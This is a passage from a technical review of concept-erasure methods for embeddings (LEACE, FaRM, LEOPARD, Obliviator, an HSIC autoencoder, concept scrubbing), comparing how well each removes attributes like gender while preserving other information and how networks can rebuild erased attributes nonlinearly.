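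Scattering embeddings can also degrade the other information in them. When Saillenfest and Lemberger tested both methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies, accuracy for gender fell to 58.8% with FaRM and 56.4% with KRaM, but accuracy for profession also fell, from 80.0% to 55.6% and 51.4% respectively. On the tweets, both methods lowered accuracy for dialect to 53.7% but lowered accuracy for sentiment only from 75.8% to 73.9%. DeepMoji's fine-tuning for sentiment may have made sentiment easier to preserve.

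Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, measures directly how much the class distributions differ. It uses a kernel *k* as a measure of similarity and computes

average *k*(red, red) + average *k*(blue, blue) − 2 × average *k*(red, blue)

where each average is over pairs of embeddings from the classes named. With an ordinary dot product as the kernel, this is the squared length of the mean difference. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The pair (*g*, *gz*) illustrates the difference. The red points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the blue points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The dot product gives zero because both means are zero. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives an average similarity of 0.51 within each class and 0.14 between them, so the total is about 0.75.

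LEOPARD searches for the orthogonal projection that minimises this quantity while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. In the example, it could keep *g* and delete *gz*, which would make the two classes identical. The method works better when LEACE first removes the mean difference, because minimising the Gaussian measure doesn't force the means to match exactly.

The number of dimensions kept controls the trade-off between removing gender and preserving profession. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession; with 50, it was 54.1% for both. A projection deletes whole directions, so if a nonlinear pattern extends over hundreds of them, LEOPARD has to delete most of those directions, along with everything else they encode.

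Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a neural encoder. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between features of the embedding and features of the attribute. With a Gaussian kernel, these features are rich enough that HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent. Obliviator trains the encoder to reduce this dependence while preserving the dependence between the edited embedding and the original. A supervised version also preserves dependence on the labels of a chosen task, such as profession. Obliviator then selects the features that keep the most information without covarying with the attribute, and passes them to another round.

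Akbari and colleagues warn that an encoder with too little training may fail to preserve useful information. But if they train it for too long before adding the erasure term, it can learn patterns so complex that the smooth functions used to detect the attribute no longer constrain them. Avitan and colleagues point out another limitation. The edited embedding may have a different number of coordinates from the original, so it can't always go back into the model that produced it.

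Avitan and colleagues found that Obliviator left their probe about 3 to 4 points above the baseline, compared with 0 to 2 for MANCE++. The size of that gap is hard to judge because Obliviator keeps the damage below 1 point in all 39 combinations in one of their tables, but in only 13 in another.

### An autoencoder with a theorem

Maintaining a high HSIC with the original embedding isn't quite the same as preserving information. Multiplying an embedding by a constant changes its HSIC but loses nothing, because anyone can divide by the constant again. Simai and colleagues therefore use reconstruction to measure what an edit preserves. Their encoder *e* turns the embedding *x* into a shorter one, *x′* = *e*(*x*), with 512 numbers. A decoder *d* receives *x′* together with the true attribute *z* and tries to rebuild *x*. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

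average of ‖*x* − *d*(*x′*, *z*)‖² + *λ* HSIC(*x′*, *z*)

The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises dependence on the attribute. Since the decoder receives *z* separately, the encoder doesn't have to store it. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms and is 5 in the main experiments. The researchers also rescale *x′* to a fixed length before computing the HSIC. Otherwise the encoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every embedding, without removing the attribute.

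Their theorem says that this is the right objective. If *X′* is a function of *X* and is independent of the attribute *Z*, then

*I*(*X*; *X′*) = *H*(*X* | *Z*) − *H*(*X* | *X′*, *Z*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the edit. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the original embedding when the edited embedding and the attribute are known. If the decoder rebuilds *X* perfectly, this uncertainty is zero. If the edited embedding is also independent of the attribute, no other embedding independent of the attribute can retain more information about *X*.

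Under the theorem's assumptions, the edited embedding also keeps all the content worth keeping other than the attribute. The theorem assumes that the attribute and this other content together determine each embedding, that different combinations of the two give different embeddings, and that the attribute is statistically independent of the other content. Simai and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised, and the biographies violate it if profession is part of the content to keep.

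None of this guarantees that training on a finite sample will reach the ideal solution. It may settle on an edit that is neither perfectly independent nor perfectly reconstructible. The paper has a second guarantee for imperfect reconstruction, but it covers only the preservation of other content. It doesn't guarantee erasure, since an encoder that copied *x* would allow perfect reconstruction and erase nothing. The theorem is also consistent with Belrose and colleagues' conjecture that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it, because it doesn't establish how hard the ideal edit is to find.

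Whether the edit works therefore has to be tested, and the evidence is better than for the other methods because Simai and colleagues tried several families of probe. The table gives the probes' accuracies on edited BERT embeddings of the biographies, where the baseline for gender is 53.7%.

| Probe | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 73.3% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 75.4% |
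| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% |

The choice of probe mattered more for tweets labelled by whether they mention another user. A neural network predicted the dialect with 52.9% accuracy, close to the baseline of 50.1%, but a nearest-neighbours classifier reached 57.3%.

A direct test of independence also found a remainder in the tweets. The researchers computed the HSIC on 20 separate subsamples of held-out tweets and compared each value with values for the same tweets with shuffled labels. If the edited embeddings were independent of dialect, about one test in 20 should have detected dependence by chance. The test detected no dependence with 1,000 tweets per subsample, but with 5,000 it detected dependence in 13 of 20 subsamples for the mention data and 10 of 20 for the sentiment data. The edit therefore did not make the embeddings independent of dialect, although the remaining dependence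 is weak, with an HSIC at least 67 times smaller than for the original embeddings.

### Comparison on the biographies

Three of the papers tested their methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies.

| Edit | Gender | Profession | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% | All three papers |
| Kernel erasure | 97.4% | 78.2% | Iskander and colleagues |
| IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% | Iskander and colleagues |
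| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

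The papers used different probes and slightly different versions of the data, so differences of a point or two between their results mean little. Simai and colleagues also trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, which makes every method they tested look somewhat better than it would in a typical run.

Still, FaRM and KRaM lowered accuracy on profession by 24 and 29 points, while the autoencoder lowered it by about 6 for similar accuracy on gender. So most of the loss with FaRM and KRaM came from the methods themselves, not from a necessary conflict between hiding gender and predicting profession. The autoencoder also did better than Obliviator on embeddings from three other language models. For one of them, LLaMA-3.2-1B, the comparison is at a weaker level of erasure, with gender still predictable 63% of the time and profession 81%.

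### The cost of a correlation

Even an ideal edit has to lose something if the attribute is correlated with the task. Take the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, with 100 people:

| | Nurses | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 40 |

If the edited embedding is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it must predict "nurse" equally often for women and men, say for *n* of the 50 people in each group. Since 40 women and 10 men are nurses, the classifier makes at least |40 − *n*| mistakes among the women and at least |*n* − 10| among the men. These add up to at least 30 mistakes among the 100 people whatever *n* is, so accuracy can't exceed 70%, even if the original embedding revealed everyone's profession perfectly.

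An edit can reach this limit by deleting gender and changing the encoded occupation of 30 of the 40 female nurses to "surgeon". The embedding then encodes "nurse" for 10 women and 10 men, and the correct occupation for 70 people. If men and women were equally likely to be nurses, the same argument would give no limit below 100%.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives a limit in bits. It assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings and that no embedding occurs in more than one class. If the edited embedding *X′* is independent of the attribute *Z*, then

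*I*(*X*; *X′*) ≤ *H*(*X* | *Z*)

If the embedding consists of gender and profession alone, it contains 1.72 bits, of which 1 bit is gender. The other 0.72 bits are the uncertainty about someone's profession once we know their gender. By the autoencoder's theorem, an edit that erases gender can keep at most these 0.72 bits. The paper also gives a limit for partial erasure. An edit that keeps *u* bits must reveal at least *u* − *H*(*X* | *Z*) bits about the attribute. Here *H*(*X* | *Z*) is 0.72 bits, so keeping 1 bit would reveal at least 0.28 bits about gender.

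An edited embedding can reach the limit in bits and still not be useful. Consider an edit that keeps only whether a person works in the more common profession for their gender. The answer is yes for 80% of women and 80% of men, so it is independent of gender. Together with gender, it determines the profession, so a decoder given both could rebuild the original embedding perfectly, and the edit therefore keeps the full 0.72 bits. But among both the people with a "yes" and those with a "no", half are nurses and half are surgeons, so the edited embedding on its own is useless for predicting profession. As with the subgroups described earlier, it also reveals the gender of anyone whose profession is known.

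The autoencoder's theorem applies to this edit if "everything else" means the yes-or-no answer, but not if it has to include profession. So even a perfectly trained autoencoder guarantees only that the edited embedding keeps as much information as possible, and that information may not be useful for a particular task.

Simai and colleagues measured the effect of correlation in a simulation. They generated embeddings from three independent quantities and an attribute with four equally common values, then made the attribute depend more and more on the first quantity. After the edit, a neural probe predicted the attribute no better than chance, however strong the dependence was. The other two quantities stayed almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became gradually harder to recover. The edit therefore mostly removed information that could not be kept without revealing the attribute.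 Real embeddings are a harder case because they have hundreds of coordinates and nobody knows which content is independent of the attribute.

With photographs of faces, too, erasing an attribute did more damage to others that were strongly correlated with it. Avitan and colleagues erased each of the 40 attributes in CelebA and measured the loss of accuracy on five others, using either the least or the most correlated ones. For example, "male" was most strongly correlated with wearing lipstick, at about 0.8 in magnitude. MANCE++ kept the average loss within 1 point for 39 of the 40 attributes when the five others were the least correlated, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. Some of that extra damage may come from the method, since the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost with an ideal edit.

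The same uncertainty applies to the biographies. The autoencoder's loss of about 6 points suggests that gender can be nearly erased from BERT's vectors without losing more than that, and a better edit might lose less.

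## Does the remainder affect models that use the edited embedding?

A probe can find information that a downstream model never uses. Whether a model uses the remainder depends on the computations that follow the edit and on whether the model was trained before or after it. In several experiments, nonlinear models trained after linear erasure learned to use what the edit had left. Evidence about networks with fixed weights is weaker and mostly shows that they rely on linearly encoded information.

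### A single linear layer

Suppose a classifier computes one weighted sum of the edited embedding for each profession and predicts the profession with the highest sum. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, shows that whether the predictions can reveal an erased attribute depends on how many professions the classifier can predict, even though the sums are linear.

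With two possible predictions, the classifier answers "yes" if a linear score of the embedding exceeds a threshold. Someone who sees only the answer can guess gender by treating "yes" as a sign of a woman or as a sign of a man. Either rule is also a linear classifier on the embedding, so it can't guess gender more accurately than the best linear classifier can. For example, if men and women are equally common and no linear classifier can guess gender with more than 51% accuracy, the shares of women and men who get a "yes" differ by at most two percentage points.

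Equal class means don't guarantee this. In the earlier example where a threshold was right 67% of the time, a classifier that answered "yes" to positive values would answer "yes" for two thirds of the red points and one third of the blue ones.

When a classifier has more than two possible predictions, they can reveal the attribute completely even if its scores reveal nothing on average. For example, the four points of the embedding (*g*, *gz*) form a square, with each attribute value at two opposite corners. Suppose a classifier predicts classes A, B, C and D using the weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), respectively.

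| Embedding | *z* | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | C |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | D |

Every score averages zero for both values of *z*, but *z* is always +1 when A or B has the highest score and −1 when C or D does. Picking the highest score is the nonlinear step. A softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, has the same effect. If we triple all the weights, it gives the correct corner a probability of 99.5%.

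Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's vectors for the biographies after using R-LACE to erase gender. They trained a softmax classifier together with a second classifier that predicted gender from its output, so that the output would contain as much information about gender as possible. When the softmax classifier had four to eight classes, its output was enough to recover almost all the gender information.

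Those classes had nothing to do with profession, and the two classifiers together amount to a small neural network, so a nonlinear probe has again succeeded. When the researchers trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish pairs of professions, the predictions revealed much less about gender. The first result still refutes an earlier argument that a language model's output layer can't recover an erased attribute because it is linear. The layer ends in a softmax over the whole vocabulary, and softmax is nonlinear.

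### True positive rates on the biographies

LEACE made a profession classifier treat men and women more alike, but refitting the classifier reversed much of the gain. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in the true positive rate, which is the share of a profession's members that the classifier recognises. If it recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.2. They combined the gaps for all 28 professions by taking the square root of the average squared gap. This figure fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after LEACE and rose to 0.158 after refitting, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. Before refitting, LEACE also reduced the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392.

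The refitted classifier must be using some difference between the edited embeddings of men and women in the same profession. That difference could be linear, because LEACE can leave men and women within a profession with different mean embeddings. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because Naowarat and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover almost no information about gender even when they used separate biographies to fit LEACE, train the probe and test it.

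Linear guardedness can even force a gap when gender and profession are correlated, for the same reason as in the earlier example of 200 hospital patients. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows this effect in a linear classifier that detects collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. Before erasure, the classifier did better on patients with a chest tube (an AUROC of 0.949) than on patients without one (0.886). After LEACE erased the linear information about the tube, it did worse on patients with a tube (0.614) than on those without (0.808).

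Choosing the linear edit more carefully may not help if the classifier is then retrained. If two projections delete the same direction, a linear classifier retrained to its optimum makes the same predictions after either one, provided that training doesn't penalise large weights. The classifier can adjust its weights to cancel any other difference between the projections.

So the rise to 0.158 shows that retraining can bring back much of the bias, but it doesn't show that the classifier used a nonlinear remainder. The X-ray results are better evidence that a model can use such a remainder, because the researchers also trained a small neural network to make the diagnosis. LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis by 0.176 but the network's by only 0.021, from 0.918 to 0.897. The network had therefore recovered diagnostic information that the linear classifier could no longer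 use.

The network's diagnostic score also predicted who had a tube better than the linear classifier's did. After LEACE, the AUROC was 0.880 for the network's score and 0.569 for the linear classifier's. The network may not have detected the tube itself, since the true diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. Even so, linear erasure had almost no effect on what the output revealed about the tube when the model using the edited embedding was nonlinear.

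### Erasing an attribute inside a network

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), erases an attribute from a network's activations and measures how much the predictions worsen. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe three further checks. The activations must contain the attribute before the erasure, the predictions must worsen more than they do after an equally large random deletion, and explicitly restoring the attribute should recover most of the performance.

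Belrose and colleagues applied the method to BERT, erasing part of speech from one layer at a time and letting the later layers run normally. Erasing it with LEACE hardly changed BERT's word predictions at any layer before the eighth and worsened them most at layer 11. INLP, which deleted many more dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues conclude that part of speech has most of its effect in layer 11.

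The effect in early layers may also be small because later layers rebuild the erased attribute. An edited activation can still identify the word, and if that word is "table", a later layer could recover the information that it is probably a noun. An edit at layer 3 leaves many layers in which this could happen, while an edit at layer 11 leaves almost none. Erasing the attribute from one layer at a time therefore can't show whether the network doesn't need it or rebuilds it later.

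Concept scrubbing, also from Belrose and colleagues, addresses this by erasing the attribute at every layer:

1. Fit LEACE to the activations entering the first layer, and edit them.
2. Run the edited activations through that layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the activations in all later layers. Edits fitted separately to the original network might miss information that reappears after an earlier edit.

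They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the edits and the same number to test them. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
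|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information in LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73, while deleting the same number of random dimensions had no measurable effect. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

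The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the edit can also damage other information. SAL is meant to remove the same linear information as LEACE, but it ignores correlations between coordinates, and it raised the loss to 3.24. The extra 1.51 bits must come mostly from damage to other information. LEACE probably does some of this damage too. With LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that ignores context, so the edit must have disrupted more than the model's knowledge of grammar. As Samanta and colleagues point out, LEACE guarantees a minimal change to the embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the embedding will still work for every other task.

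### The case that networks use linear features

Belrose and colleagues argue that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary for deep networks, because interpretability researchers have had success describing the networks' features as linear subspaces. On this view, a nonlinear probe measures what an outside observer could extract, while the network itself reads attributes linearly, so linear erasure would be enough to test whether the network relies on an attribute.

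In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this question without training a probe. They used the model's own next-word predictions to measure information about attributes such as verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk".

Guerner and colleagues' method has to account for words that correlate with grammatical number. Suppose a text uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, and 30% of its verbs are "walk". An embedding with no number direction would still reveal the number perfectly by indicating which verb comes next, so it would contain 0.88 bits of information about number. The researchers therefore split each embedding into the component that the edit deletes and the remainder, then combined the two parts from different contexts. If the model's choice between singular and plural verbs still depends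 on the remainder, the edit has missed something that the model uses.

For verbal number, the single dimension identified by LEACE contained a large share of the information by this measure. In two language models, changing the embedding along that dimension changed whether the model produced a singular or a plural verb. The same kind of control failed for grammatical gender in French. These results support the linear view for verbal number, but they come from embeddings that the model uses directly to predict the next word. Because so little computation follows, a nonlinear remainder would be hard for the model to use there.

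Ordinary training may also favour linear features. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) cites evidence that networks learn to use differences between class means and covariances before more complicated patterns. If an attribute is available linearly throughout training, later layers have little need to learn a second way of reading it.

### How later layers can rebuild the attribute

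The opposing view is that a network has nonlinear layers, so it can decode the remainder as a nonlinear probe does. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* how a very common type of layer can both create a nonlinear remainder and decode it. This layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

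Suppose *g* and *z* are each +1 or −1, and one unit computes ReLU(*g* + *z*). The result is 2 if both are +1 and 0 otherwise, which is the same as

ReLU(*g* + *z*) = ½(1 + *g* + *z* + *gz*)

The unit's output therefore contains both *z* and the product *gz*, although the task did not require the product. A linear edit can remove *z* and leave *gz*.

The next ReLU layer can reverse this. If it receives *g* and *gz*, it can compute

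|*g* + *gz*| − |*g* − *gz*| = 2*z*

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, because |*t*| = ReLU(*t*) + ReLU(−*t*), so four units and a weighted sum make the attribute linearly readable again. For inputs other than +1 and −1, the same combination gives a compressed version of the product and keeps its sign.

Fel and colleagues found signs of this in DINOv2, an image model. They trained all of its weights to tell land birds from water birds, using 2,066 images that showed every land bird against land and every water bird against water. During training, LEACE erased linear information about the background at layer 9. Afterwards, a new linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59 at that layer, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The embeddings of the two background classes had equal means, but their covariances pointed in different directions. Within two layers, linear probes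 could detect the background again.

Editing one layer to remove an attribute doesn't keep it out of later layers. The experiment doesn't show how much of the nonlinear pattern came from training and how much was already there. Being able to read the background linearly also doesn't prove that the model used it to classify birds. When the researchers erased the background from the last layer instead, nonlinear probes could no longer detect it either, so the remainder isn't inevitable even in this model.

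### Networks that train under linear erasure

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* tested whether networks can learn an attribute after all linear information about it has been removed. It used LEACE to give all classes of images the same mean, then trained networks from scratch to recognise the classes. The networks still learned them, but more slowly, as measured by description length. On one version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, description length rose by about 19% for a simple network and about 2% for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image classifier. The rise for ConvNeXt V2 was within the variation between runs.

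The study tried a further edit that also makes the class covariances equal. This edit applies a different transformation to each class, so, like Oracle LEACE, it can add information about the label. Two modern architectures learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the unedited images. They had learned to use traces that the edit had introduced.

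These networks could only use nonlinear patterns, because the erased attribute was the one they had to predict. Belrose and colleagues had left open whether a network trained under linear erasure would also learn to *encode* an attribute nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues have since observed this in a small network with one ReLU block before the edit and one after it. They refitted the edit at regular intervals during 6,000 training steps. The best possible accuracy on the network's task was 80.6% with the attribute and 65.2% without it.

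The outcome depended on how often they refitted it:

| | Refitted every 20 steps or more | Refitted every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the attribute that a linear probe explains | 90–93% | At most 1.4% |
| Accuracy just after a fresh erasure | About 50% | 80% |

When the intervals between edits were long, the network rebuilt a linear encoding in a new direction before the next edit. This happens quickly because the later block already uses certain directions, and training leads the earlier block to encode the missing attribute along them. The new encoding shares its direction with other useful features, so the next erasure lowered accuracy below 65.2%.

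When the intervals between edits were short, each edit deleted the linear encoding before it could grow, while the nonlinear encoding kept growing. The network was almost as accurate as it would have been without the edits. A neural probe explained 99% of the variance in the attribute, and the remaining encoding was approximately the product of the attribute and another feature, as in *gz*.

The same experiment helps to reconcile the two views. A neural probe could already explain 98% of the variance in the attribute immediately after the first erasure, so the nonlinear pattern was already present. Training then strengthened it, and the later block learned to use it. The networks refitted at long intervals had not learned to use the pattern, and they failed as soon as a fresh edit removed the linear encoding. A network with fixed weights would behave the same way if it had always been able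 to read the attribute linearly.

The result comes from a single run of a very small network, on a task where the attribute added 15 points of accuracy. A large model that gains little from an attribute would be less likely to learn a nonlinear encoding of it.
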